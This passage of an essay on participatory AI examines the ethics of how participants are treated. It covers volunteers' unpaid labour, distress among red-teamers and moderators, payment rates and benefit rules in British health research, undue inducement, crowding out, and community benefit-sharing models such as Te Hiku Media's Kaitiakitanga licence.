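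Loyalty to friends can have the same effect, even when the organisers are uneasy about it. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, who helped to invent the case of Thuy, also co-led *World Wide Dishes*, a dataset of photographs and descriptions of food from around the world. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. They relied on "community ambassadors", who recruited contributors in their home countries. Appeals on social media brought in less than the ambassadors had hoped, so they wrote to friends and relatives individually. A month-long campaign in April 2024 collected 765 dishes from 106 regions.

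The project had no money to pay contributors, so ambassadors were asking people close to them to work for nothing, and some became selective about whom they approached. To encourage submissions, they also showed people how poorly existing AI systems represented their region. Some later felt conflicted about drawing on contributors' own motivation this way. One ambassador had run free classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them. Her record was a good reason to trust her, but it also helped the project get unpaid work.

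This is a weak case of exploitation. The organisers told volunteers how much work to expect and what would happen to the data, which they released openly. They also made ambassadors co-leaders and coauthors. The organisers mostly gained a dataset and some publications. However, both the doubts and the reassurances come from ambassadors who were also organisers. Contributors appear in the paper only through the ambassadors' recollections, so we can't tell from it whether contributors felt free to refuse.

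Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed 12 contributors and staff at Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation that builds datasets for detecting online abuse. In one project, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote Hindi prompts to test how safely language models respond on hate and sexual violence. Tattle paid them about ten times the usual industry rate in India. Most interviewees were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the project's purpose.

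An assistant professor compared the money to a gift, but acknowledged that not everyone could afford to see it that way. A writer and technology policy consultant who had previously worked with Tattle declined to join because of the pay. When commitment to a cause makes up for low pay, people who can't afford to work for less drop out, and interviews with those who remain will make the terms look better than they are. The lead researcher had also worked on the project and helped Tattle develop its compensation principles, which may have made it harder for interviewees to complain. Even so, these interviews are evidence that not everyone who cites a cause has fallen for a manipulative appeal.

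### Harm from the content itself

An organiser may pay a participant for her time without either of them taking into account the distress the work causes her. Many projects ask people to look at demeaning or violent material because those targeted by a stereotype are often the best at recognising it, but their experience of being targeted can also make the task more painful.

Participants can be exposed to harmful content as early as the instructions. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes workshops on the safety of image generators in the Global South, where organisers showed participants an example of each kind of harm. For hate and harassment, they used the prompt "Indian man eating with hands on a street". The picture showed a malnourished-looking, partly unclothed person sitting in the middle of the road with food in his hand. Participants needed some example to understand the task, but an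 organiser could describe such a picture in words first and let people choose whether to see it.

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares this work with content moderation, where repeated exposure to disturbing material has well-documented effects on mental health. Moderators review what other people have posted, but red-teamers play a role and create the distressing exchange together with the model. Both often have to keep their work confidential, which makes public recognition unlikely.

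*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce insults and stereotypes about people like themselves, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

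Distress and negative mood both rose sharply, by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants became more conscious of stigma, and their esteem for their own group fell, though this drop only just reached statistical significance. Their individual self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or began to think their future might not turn out well.

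Yet 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Some felt empowered by protecting others from biased AI. An organiser who excluded these participants for their own good would have taken away something they valued.

The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbots' answers from that of spending 45 minutes on a painful subject. Participants filled in the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, so the results don't show how long the distress lasted. Kim and colleagues screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, offered counselling, and let anyone stop with full pay. Projects without these precautions might do more harm.

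Participants can't weigh a harm that the organiser hides from them. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a content moderator, whom they call Fiona, who did not realise that her work was training an AI system. During recruitment, the company told her the job might be slightly challenging and showed her samples. The videos she had to moderate were gruesome and came from the war in her home country. She described nightmares, insomnia and suicidal thoughts, and said the company gave the moderators no chance to talk to anyone. She agreed to the job shown in the samples, so it is doubtful that she consented to the work she was given.

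Another interviewee, Falen, annotates mental health material for an AI company and can exchange a session she finds too hard for a different one. Tattle reduced the exposure for everyone by holding workshops no more than once a week, for at most 90 minutes, and opening the documents only during them. Contributors worked in groups, and those on the Hindi project had access to counsellors trained in treating trauma. Such precautions cost money and slow a project down, which gives an organiser in a hurry a reason to skip them.

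### Asking the same few people

Organisers tend to look for participants where they already have contacts. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually started the recruitment and often worked through organisations. They also interviewed five researchers, chosen from ten they already knew of, and admit that their own networks shaped the selection. The habit is understandable, since a known organisation answers emails and can vouch for a stranger, but each successful project makes that organisation a more obvious choice for the next team.

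Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Ourselves Together*, use the term "epistemic burden" for the toll on an oppressed group of educating the privileged people who run participatory projects and benefit from them. They build on Berenstain's concept of epistemic exploitation, but apply it to well-meaning design research, using examples from their own work.

After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, four researchers began examining official records of killings by police in Los Angeles County. The records were late, incomplete and inconsistent, and more than 50 people came to an event to help make sense of them. The researchers learned that local groups had been going door to door to collect their own accounts of police violence. Two of the groups did not want better official data, because they wanted to abolish the institutions that produced it.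 The researchers now think that by concentrating on government records, they drew attention away from the community's own work and treated its evidence as less legitimate.

Academics and journalists used a later project's database without crediting the youth organisation behind it, an organiser there told student interviewers in 2020. The organisation had worked with bereaved families to persuade California to open reports of killings by police to public requests, and volunteers had then copied the reports into the database. The organiser, who called academia "inherently exploitative", said researchers had also won grants for similar work while the families' years of effort went unrecognised.

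Her organisation had taken part in the earlier Los Angeles project, so even the interview that revealed these burdens was another request to the same people. The students had invited 12 organisations, of which eight agreed and four never replied. From those eight, the researchers chose five that were willing to work with academics. Choosing willing partners is considerate, but it also directs new requests to the organisations that agreed to earlier ones.

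This evidence is detailed, but it comes from only two sources, the researchers' criticism of their own project and one organiser's account. Neither project built an AI system. However, the burden comes from the requests and from how academia distributes rewards, and AI researchers work under the same rewards. *Beyond the Individual* (2025), a framework for research on online communities, suggests that researchers check which subgroups earlier studies have targeted. A public list of proposed, current and completed studies would help, because a team can't tell on its own how many others have already asked.

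### Pressure on the organiser

Some organisers want to offer better terms but can't get the money. Tattle's bid for the Hindi project won funding only as a pilot, and its staff concluded that funders would find the same approach too expensive for larger datasets. The founder of another data-work firm told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new companies quote very low rates to win contracts, so companies that try to pay fairly lose the work. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 members of community organisations about their partnerships with AI teams and found that funding agendas had a pervasive influence. An organiser that depends on a funder has limited freedom to let participants change the plan.

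In companies, the pressure can extend to what participants say. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviews ended about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier period. Most interviewees thought well of public participation, but few could describe projects in their own companies in detail. They said that it was expensive, that nobody was clearly responsible for it, and that colleagues wanted to know how it would raise revenue. The method they mentioned most was consulting outsiders, usually experts rather than members of the public.

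One interviewee at a large company was satisfied with the funding and other support for participatory work, but said this support came with pressure to produce the desired result. On one project, the instruction was to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviewee also said consultation could be used as a defence, with colleagues saying they had talked to "some Black people" who "said it's fine". A company that behaves like this is paying for approval rather than advice. Participants who object have little bargaining power, because the company can keep asking until somebody agrees.

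Both remarks come from one person, so they show only that such pressure existed in one company. Outsiders would find it hard to learn how common it was. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that companies had little reason to publish their experiences of participation, and might regard them as intellectual property or a risk to their reputation. Three of the 12 interviewees refused to be quoted.

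## Paying participants

An organiser with enough money can at least pay the people it involves. Park (2022) makes a general argument for doing so in *Making AI Inclusive*, a white paper for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. Her first principle is that all participation is a form of labour and that organisers should recognise it.

Park starts from the premise that AI systems depend on the public for large amounts of data. She defines participation as any direct or indirect contribution to creating, developing, deploying or sustaining an AI system, and counts all of it as work. She concludes that organisers need active consent, which means asking people, letting them opt out and offering compensation to those who take part. The right compensation can depend on how passive the contribution is, what it is for and how much expertise it takes.

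The step from dependence to labour is doubtful. A model trained on Victorian novels depends on the novelists, but they never worked for its developer. Park's definition covers both someone who gives up an afternoon because an organiser asked her to and someone whose old blog posts end up in a training set, but their claims differ. The first has a worker's claim to payment for her time. The second's complaint is that a company is profiting from something she made for other reasons, which a licence fee might address but an hourly wage wouldn't.

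### A workshop guest, a translator and a CAPTCHA

The labour argument for payment is strongest for workshop participants, because the organiser asks for particular hours of their time and they do roughly what a consultant would do for a fee.

A volunteer translator may put in just as much effort but want to donate it. Park's rule allows this because it requires only an offer of compensation, which she can decline. The offer matters more when a company will sell the result than when the translator's own community will own it and use it for free.

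A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle that a website uses to tell people from software, for example by asking the visitor to pick out every square containing a traffic light. Some operators have used the answers to label data. The visitor is doing work for the operator and may have little choice about it, since refusing can mean losing access to the website. But if her time is worth $20 an hour, a ten-second puzzle is worth less than six cents, and sending her the money could cost more than that. A million such puzzles would come to about $55,600 of labour. An operator could spend that much on something for users in general, or offer a test whose answers it doesn't reuse. Park asks how organisations will compensate "passive participants", such as people who supply training data, but leaves the answer to each project.

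The argument establishes more about consent than about wages. All three people should know what their effort is for and be able to refuse. Only the workshop guest and, if she wants it, the translator have a clear claim to an hourly rate.

### What a payment is for

Reimbursement covers what a participant spends to take part and leaves her no better off, but it can still be the larger part of the cost. *Paying people who receive benefits* (2021), a briefing from Britain's Social Care Institute for Excellence, gives the invented example of a man with a learning disability who attends two meetings a month for a fee of £200. He needs a support worker to travel with him and help him follow the discussion, which costs £180. If the charity running the meetings didn't cover that, he would have £20 left for eight hours of meetings. In its *Guidance on payment for public partners*, the Medical Research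 Council, a public funder, allows advances on expenses for people who can't afford to wait for a refund.

Payment for time compensates people for hours they could have spent on something else, usually at one rate for everybody, while payment for expertise depends on what the person knows. The National Health Council (2021), an American association of patient groups and other health organisations, takes the second approach in its principles for paying patients. It recommends a fair market value that reflects the patient's knowledge and networks, with room to negotiate as a freelancer would. It also says that an organisation shouldn't pay very different amounts for the same work, and that online work should pay about as much as work in person.

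In participatory AI, paying a market rate for expertise may mean paying very little for experience that many people share, such as claiming unemployment benefit. MRC avoids this problem by paying public partners at a rate equivalent to what its own committee members receive for a similar contribution. It therefore pays the claimant and the professor as advisers doing the same job, regardless of what either could earn elsewhere.

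Participants may also receive something other than money, which Bondi and colleagues would accept as compensation. *Payment for Public Involvement in Health and Care Research* (2023), a guide by Health and Care Research Wales and other British health research bodies, lists gifts, training, honorary appointments and access to facilities such as a library. Some of these are very valuable to the right person, though people can't use them to pay rent. A community group might prefer a working transcription tool to a few hundred pounds, but the organiser can't assume so.

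Organisers disagree on whether training is a benefit or a burden. ARC East of England (2026), a regional health research body, doesn't normally pay people for attending training. PIRU, a policy research unit, pays £27.50 an hour for training and £35 for involvement in research (*Payment, recognition and reward policy*, 2026). Paying seems right when the training mainly prepares someone for the organiser's project, but a general course that someone chose for their own career is closer to a benefit.

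### Counting the hours

Suppose an organiser invites twenty people to six two-hour sessions about an AI system and pays each of them $40 a session, for a total of $4,800. Counting only the time in sessions, the rate is $20 an hour. Each session also requires an hour of reading beforehand and an hour of travel, which lowers the rate to $10 an hour.

| What the organiser pays for at $20 an hour | Each session | Total for the project | Earned per hour given |
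|---|---|---|---|
| Session only | $40 | $4,800 | $10 |
| Session and preparation | $60 | $7,200 | $15 |
| Session, preparation and travel | $80 | $9,600 | $20 |

Participants also have costs. If a parent on the lowest of these rates pays a babysitter $12 an hour for the three hours she is out of the house, she keeps $4 from each session, or $1 for every hour she gives.

ARC East of England follows the middle row. It pays £110 for a two-hour meeting that needs two hours of preparation, or £27.50 an hour. It reimburses travel costs, but its rates don't cover travel time.

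Flat fees can obscure the time participants spend preparing. MRC offers £82.50 for a half-day activity that requires preparation. Someone who reads for two hours and then attends for three and a half earns £15 an hour, below the standard rate of £27.50. Its guidance does tell organisers to say in advance how long the work is likely to take, so participants can work out their hourly rate before accepting.

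### Rates in health research

Health research bodies have long paid the public for advice and, unlike most AI projects, they publish their rates. Many British organisations follow those of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a large public funder. UCLH BRC's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research* reports that on 16 December 2025 the NIHR raised its rates by 10 per cent, to between £13.80 and £495 depending on the activity, and said it would review them every three years.

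NIHR had not changed the rates since 2009. Walker and Annand (2026), in *Why we updated our co-production payment rates (and what it means)*, cite a Bank of England figure of 61 per cent for inflation between 2009 and November 2025. Even after the rise, the rates are worth only a little over two-thirds of what they were in 2009. Walker runs an organisation for patient and public involvement, and Annand is a researcher at the Centre for Care, a British research centre. After Walker asked why the centre still used the old figures, it adjusted them for inflation and now pays £40 for an hour, £240 for an all-day meeting and £480 for an all-day meeting that needs substantial preparation.

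Other British bodies pay less for similar work, so a participant's fee can depend as much on who invited her as on what she does. The MRC and ARC East of England pay £165 for a full day. The Institute of Mental Health (2026) pays £330 for a day with substantial preparation, such as chairing a long meeting.

NIHR's rate increase doesn't apply to community organisations or research participants, as University of York's *Payment for public involvement in research rate increase* notes. Here "research participants" means the people a study examines, not members of the public who advise on it. AI projects blur that distinction. Someone who tries to provoke a chatbot is both advising the developers about its faults and producing data for them to analyse, so an organiser could choose whichever category costs less.

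In the United States, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) funds research that involves patients as partners. In *Dedicated Funds for Engagement & Partner Compensation*, PCORI asks teams whether partners' pay reflects their expertise, role and contributions, and how far partners helped to decide its type and amount. PCORI's compensation framework ties pay to the intensity of a partner's involvement, and PCORI wants teams to budget for engagement from the start.

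The National Health Council drew up a sample budget for a PCORI award with a limit of $250,000. Twelve advisory board members are paid $2,000 each, or $24,000 in total, and people who attend listening sessions share $21,000 in stipends. These payments total $45,000, about 18 per cent of the $244,000 in listed costs. Meeting rooms, recording equipment and food for the listening sessions cost $50,000, more than the board members and attendees are paid altogether.

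### Rates in participatory AI

AI projects are harder to compare because they report their payments differently, if at all. Tattle paid about ten times the usual industry rate in India, while *World Wide Dishes* did not pay its contributors. In 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays people to record and label speech, guaranteed at least $5 an hour, far above India's minimum wage.

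The Partnership on AI also had to decide whom to pay when it convened a task force to write its advice on public engagement. Park discloses in *Guidance for Inclusive AI* that it paid honoraria to "qualifying" members, but doesn't give the amount or say what qualified them. Members included staff of Google, Apple and IBM as well as academics and advocates, and Park acknowledges that all of them already earned more than a living wage from professional work in the field. Paying only some of them could still be fair, because a freelancer loses a day's income by attending a meeting and someone whose employer pays for the day does not.

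The resulting advice doesn't specify pay rates. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* asks companies whether they have budgeted for stipends, childcare, interpreters and mental health support, and whether people can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. These are good questions, but a company could answer yes to all of them and still pay participants $5 an hour.

### Welfare benefits

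Participants who receive benefits can keep much less than the full fee. In Britain, Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, falls by 55 pence for each pound of earnings above a monthly allowance, and some claimants have no allowance. A claimant without one keeps about £12.38 of an hourly fee of £27.50. In a case SCIE describes, a hospital trust offers Chris, a claimant with no allowance, £120 for a day's seminar. He would lose £66 of his benefit the following month, so he asks the trust to give the £120 to charity.

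Other benefits can stop altogether when someone earns too much. People on Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work, may earn up to £195.50 a week, the limit since 8 December 2025, according to GOSH, a London children's hospital. If they earn more, the authorities stop the benefit pending a review, which can take months. One day at the Centre for Care's rate of £240 would put someone over the limit, while a day at £165 would not. An organiser that raises its rates to be fair can therefore harm participants unless it lets them ask for less or spread the work over several weeks.

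Benefit claimants can follow every rule and still have problems. SCIE warns that officials may mistake a high fee for evidence that a person is fit for work, or see taking part in a meeting as a sign that the person needs less care. They may also treat a fee that the person declined as if it had been paid. SCIE advises organisers to give each participant a letter for the benefits office and to arrange independent advice. Participants also need enough notice. In another SCIE example, a woman has to notify the benefits office before she can accept a fee, but her invitation arrives too late, the day before the meeting, so she attends unpaid.

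Vouchers can avoid part of the problem. The Scottish Government's *Research* guidance includes a statement from the benefits department that fees count as earnings for Universal Credit but non-cash vouchers don't. A claimant who would keep only £45 of a £100 fee can therefore keep the full value of a £100 voucher. Walker regards offers of "a shopping voucher or two" as a sign that universities don't value people's involvement, and for many participants he is surely right. It is best to let each person choose between vouchers and cash.

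These British rules were written for people consulted about public services such as health, social care and housing, so a claimant who advises a software company on a commercial product may not be able to rely on them. The problem also exists in the United States, where IPFCC, an institute for patient- and family-centred care, notes that disability regulations prevent some advisers from accepting honoraria at all.

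### Tax, payroll and identity checks

Health research bodies mostly deny that participants are workers, although one would expect participants to have workers' rights if participation is labour. NIHR calls the typical involvement payment "not a wage, but a thank you". HDR UK, the health data institute, requires participants in its public involvement activities to confirm that they understand its *Honoraria and Expenses Policy* (2026), which rules out an employment relationship.

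This suits organisers, who avoid an employer's obligations, but it can also suit participants. Health and Care Research Wales warns that putting everyone on the payroll could exclude people without the right to work or without a bank account. Payroll can also put benefits at risk. According to SCIE, when an organiser requests a tax code for a new participant, the benefits office may see the request, assume she has found a job and stop her payments.

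Under British law, whether a paid participant is an employee depends on the activity. An important factor is who controls what the person does, and how, when and where they do it. Someone who reviews a document or attends a short series of meetings is unlikely to be an employee, but a co-researcher who is a full member of the team may need an employment contract. Participants with the most substantial roles are therefore the most likely to gain an employee's protections and to face an employer's checks.

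Caution about employment status can hold fees down. The University of York's *Guidance on the payment of public contributors to research*, which predates NIHR's rise, treats anyone paid more than its set rates, then £150 a day, as a worker who must pass right-to-work checks. The Welsh guide sets no such threshold. A university that applied York's rule today would have to carry out those checks before paying someone the Centre for Care's rate.

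Participants outside employment may still owe tax. Exact reimbursement of expenses isn't taxable, but any payment beyond that may be, depending on what else the person earns. Paying fares and fees as one lump sum makes it harder for the participant to show how much was reimbursement.

Even an organiser that pays well may have a payment system that some participants can't use. Many organisations designed their systems for companies that send invoices. ARC East of England pays only by bank transfer, after the participant completes a registration form. Whatever the published rate, people without a bank account or identity documents may go unpaid unless somebody can arrange cash or a voucher.

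### Paying organisations for staff time

A charity employee who spends a day advising an AI team during working hours is already paid for her time, but the charity loses a day's work. MRC therefore doesn't pay individuals for contributions their employer already covers, but it may pay the organisation on terms agreed beforehand.

This matters particularly for small groups that receive repeated requests. A group that spends four staff days a month helping researchers gives up about a fifth of a full-time post. Paying its staff the standard public rate may not cover the group's costs, which also include rent and management. A fee based only on meeting hours also leaves out the group's work in finding participants, vouching for the organiser and dealing with anything that goes wrong.

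### Undue inducement

Some ethicists worry that a large payment can stop people from properly considering the dangers, leading them to accept risks against their better judgement. They call this undue inducement, and they worry that it happens most to people who are short of money. An offer isn't undue merely because it persuades someone, since wages are also meant to persuade people.

In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, Halpern, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the payments offered to about 1,300 people for joining two real medical trials. In a trial of treatments to stop smoking, 22 per cent of those offered nothing agreed to join, compared with 36 per cent of those offered $200 and 47 per cent of those offered $500. In a trial of a programme to encourage walking, 45 per cent of those offered nothing agreed, compared with 48 per cent of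 those offered $100 and 43 per cent of those offered $300.

The crucial question was whether money made people less sensitive to risk. If it did, payment should have made people who considered a trial dangerous almost as willing to join as those who considered it safe. The researchers found no evidence of this in either trial, nor did they find that money influenced poorer people more.

An ethics board had reviewed both trials, so the risks were limited and participants had been told about them. Most AI workshops carry less risk and pay much less than $500, so undue inducement is a poor reason to keep their fees low. The results are less reassuring for work such as moderating violent videos for months, where people may not be able to foresee the harm. Even there, lower pay wouldn't protect anyone who needed the job. Limiting exposure would protect them, and so would letting anyone stop with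 full pay, as the South Korean red-teaming study did, because nobody would have to endure another half-hour to earn the fee.

### Crowding out

Payment can also weaken the motives people already have, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who helps with a sign-language tool because she cares about it may start to see her help as a badly paid job once she is paid for it.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found such an effect in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. They sent 180 Israeli high-school students, in pairs, to collect donations for charity. Some pairs heard only a speech about the importance of the cause. Others were also promised 1 or 10 per cent of what they collected, paid from a separate fund. The unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1 per cent collected 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected 219.

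In their other experiment, 160 university students answered 50 questions from an aptitude test. Without a reward, they got 28 right on average. A reward of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer lowered the average to 23, but one or three shekels raised it to about 34. Participants offered token payments did worst in both experiments, so a $10 gift card for an afternoon may be a worse choice than a proper fee or an honest request for volunteers.

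Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, invited Swedish students to become blood donors. Among women, 52 per cent agreed with no payment, 30 per cent when offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could keep the $7 or give it to charity. The payment had no significant effect on men. An organiser can copy the charity option cheaply by offering everyone the full fee and letting them keep it, decline it or give it away.

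None of these experiments involved advising on technology, and all of them were short. They also measured how much people contributed, not whether the terms were fair. If unpaid volunteers work harder, the organiser gains more from them, which is hardly a reason to give them nothing. Payment also changes who takes part, and a test that measures only the enthusiasm of existing volunteers leaves out people who can't afford to volunteer.

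### Independence

A participant who depends on the organiser for income may hesitate to criticise its system, particularly if she hopes to be invited back. Partnership on AI sees this risk when a company consults its own employees, who may withhold criticism because they worry about their jobs.

Unpaid participants also have reasons to please the organiser, such as prestige, a reference or access to people in power. People still trust a scientist on a funding committee to give independent advice when she receives a fee. Payment threatens independence mostly when the organiser decides, after hearing the advice, whether to pay and whom to invite back. The organiser can reduce this risk by fixing the fee and the length of the appointment in advance, and by paying participants the same amount even if they advise abandoning the project. For a long appointment, an outside body such as a foundation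 or a residents' association could hold the money.

The objection is stronger when the fees are a large part of someone's income. Twelve hours of workshops at $20 an hour come to $240, which is too little to keep most people silent about a system that could cut their benefits. A community organisation that gets half its budget from one technology company has much more to lose.

### Small budgets

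Proper payment limits how many people an organiser can involve. An organiser with $4,800 can afford twenty people for six sessions at $10 for each hour they give, but only ten people at $20. If it wants a wide range of views, it may prefer to involve more people at the lower rate.

The larger group could easily be less varied. The National Health Council says many patients can't take unpaid time off, so those who volunteer probably represent a small part of the patient population. Annand says low rates also make participation viable mainly for people with financial security. Twenty people who can afford to work for $10 an hour may tell the organiser less about poverty than ten who can't. Neither source measures this effect, but at Tattle a policy consultant did decline because of low pay.

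The organiser can also ask participants for less time. Holding the sessions online removes the hour of travel, and sending a one-page summary might cut the reading to a few minutes. Twenty people would then each spend a little over two hours on a session, and $4,800 would be enough to pay each of them nearly $20 an hour. Some might need help with a device or an internet connection to take part online.

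A volunteer group building a dictionary for its own language may have no money, and a strict duty to pay would end its work. The group isn't withholding money from its contributors, and they can use what they make. A company that expects to earn millions from the same dictionary can't use its community team's $4,800 budget as an excuse, because the company set that budget.

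## Continuing shares and control over data and models

Even a good hourly fee fixes the price of a contribution before anyone knows what it will be worth. Suppose a university pays a woman $40 to read sentences aloud for an online dictionary. Three years later, it licenses the recordings to a company building a voice assistant. The $40 may have been fair for the dictionary, but she and the university never discussed using her recordings for a voice assistant.

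A single payment for data isn't unfair merely because the data later becomes more valuable. A gallery can fairly buy an unknown painter's work for a small sum, since it bears the loss if nobody wants the painting. A participant has a stronger complaint when the organiser knows much better than they do what the data could earn, or when one fee buys every future use, including uses nobody has mentioned. The complaint is stronger still when the participant's community must later pay for the product, as Thuy's might.

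Benefit sharing gives contributors or their community a continuing share of the value created from their contribution. The idea is older than modern AI. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, applies it to companies and researchers that use another country's plants, animals or microbes, or Indigenous communities' knowledge of them.

### Ways to share value and control

A royalty gives contributors a percentage of the income from their data. Dalal and colleagues suggest that licences could require one for as long as people keep using models that depict a community. Royalties also pass some of the organiser's risk to contributors. Suppose a contributor can choose between an extra $10 today and a share that will pay $30 if the data sells. If the chance of a sale is one in four, the share is worth $7.50 on average, and someone with a bill to pay should take the $10. A royalty therefore works better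 as a supplement to a fee than as a replacement for it.

A community fund collects the money for a common purpose, such as language classes. It can benefit people who never contributed, but somebody has to run it and decide what counts as a common purpose.

A licence can set terms for how the recipient uses the data, such as allowing research but forbidding surveillance, or charging only some users. Ownership gives the community more control, because a community that holds the data on its own servers can refuse a request without going to court, though it also has to pay for the servers. Dalal and colleagues list other obstacles for communities that build their own models, including a lack of training data, skilled people and capital.

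A data cooperative is a member-owned organisation that bargains collectively over its members' data. A data marketplace lists datasets from many holders so that buyers can find and license them. A marketplace may attract more buyers, but its contributors don't necessarily have a vote on how it is run.

Contributors may also have a right to withdraw their data or to veto a new use. Deleting a recording from a dataset is easy, but it doesn't remove the recording's influence on a model already trained on it. The only sure way to do that is to retrain the model without the recording, so a veto before training gives contributors more control than a right to withdraw afterwards.

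### Dividing a licence fee

Suppose 500 people record 1,000 hours of speech in their language, and a company pays $50,000 to license it. The agreement gives contributors 30 per cent, or $15,000.

| How they divide the $15,000 | Someone who recorded 20 hours | Someone who recorded half an hour | A speaker who recorded nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among the 500 | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| By hours recorded | $300 | $7.50 | $0 |
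| Common fund | Use of what the fund pays for | Use of what the fund pays for | Use of what the fund pays for |

Dividing $15,000 equally among 500 contributors is simple and gives each person $30, or $28 if each bank transfer costs $2. Kept as a common fund, the same money could pay for 750 hours of transcription at $20 an hour. That may be worth more to the language than 500 small payments, but it would do little for a contributor who is short of money this month.

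The wording of the agreement can matter more than the percentage. If contributors get 30 per cent of the income from a $50,000 fee, each receives $30. If they get 30 per cent of profit instead, and the organiser deducts $45,000 in costs, they share $1,500, or $3 each. They also need to know whether the fee buys one year's use or permanent use. If a company pays it every year for five years, a 30 per cent share of income would bring each contributor $150.

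### The CARE principles

Much of the thinking about collective control comes from Indigenous peoples, whose knowledge outsiders have long taken without consent, payment or credit. Tahu Kukutai, a Māori scholar of data sovereignty, explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024) why individual rights are not enough. Privacy law mostly protects one person at a time, but large technology companies can make inferences about whole groups. A company could get valid consent from fifty speakers of a language and learn a good deal about the other ten thousand.

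The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance in 2019. They complement the earlier FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds requirements about who benefits from the reuse of data and who decides on it.

- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the data as peoples, and not only as individuals who received a fee.
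- **Authority to control.** They have rights and interests in data about them, and the authority to govern its use.
- **Responsibility.** Anyone who works with the data must show how that work supports the people's self-determination, for example by building skills in the community.
- **Ethics.** The people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern from collection to future reuse.

CARE sets no percentage and doesn't say whose signature a company needs, so each community has to turn the principles into terms.

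Several bodies have tried to do this for AI. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the data arm of New Zealand's tribal leaders' forum published a framework for Māori data in AI in October 2025 and urged government agencies to adopt it. CODI, a coalition that promotes a multilingual internet, presents guidance in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) to help communities work out what data their language needs while protecting their ownership and consent. CODI has not yet turned the guidance into a toolkit.

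### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) recounts that by 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so Te Hiku worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to build software that recognises spoken Māori. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) puts the software's accuracy at 92 per cent and cites a report in *Time* magazine that it outperformed similar attempts by large international companies.

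Te Hiku had such recordings partly because people trusted it with them, and it doesn't claim to own them. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes the organisation as a kaitiaki, or guardian, and its Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the principle of guardianship. Under the licence, any benefit from the data goes back to the data's source, and Te Hiku reinvests it in the language. This is more like the common fund in the invented example than a royalty for each speaker.

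Te Hiku doesn't release the data openly. It decides on requests for access according to tikanga, or Māori custom. Developers who want to use its language software must sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the uses they give up include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building their own collections of Māori text or speech. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send recordings to the software remain the guardians of those recordings and can decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its service.

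The largest known sum came from the government, which awarded Te Hiku and Dragonfly NZ$13 million over seven years for Papa Reo, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019). Papa Reo is a platform for Māori language technology that should later help other small languages. The project is good evidence that a community can build useful AI without giving up its data, but it doesn't show that licence fees could have paid for the work.

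The seven years from that announcement ended in October 2026, so the terms of any further funding now matter a good deal. Te Hiku's plans are larger than its present platform. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told a business forum in 2025 that he wanted a network of small computing centres owned by Indigenous communities and run on renewable energy. Te Hiku is also a partner in a new pronunciation tool, which received NZ$1 million, according to the University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025).

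With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government laboratory made the licence its default for cultural content. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that the lab embeds the wording in each image, report or video so that the conditions are not lost by accident.

Te Hiku has to accept other people's conditions too. RNZ, the public broadcaster, set terms for access to its Māori recordings that rule out financial gain and any reuse the parties have not agreed to (RNZ, 2024). It also asked for a review of whether the resulting tools handle dialects and old names better. These terms protect the recordings but leave no licence income to share.

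### Tiered licences in Africa

A tiered licence offers the same data to different users on different terms. Dalal and colleagues describe an early plan by the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino for African datasets, under which users in developed countries might pay or accept tighter restrictions. The plan led to the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which gives freer terms to users in Africa and other developing countries. Users in richer countries are expected to return a benefit to the community.

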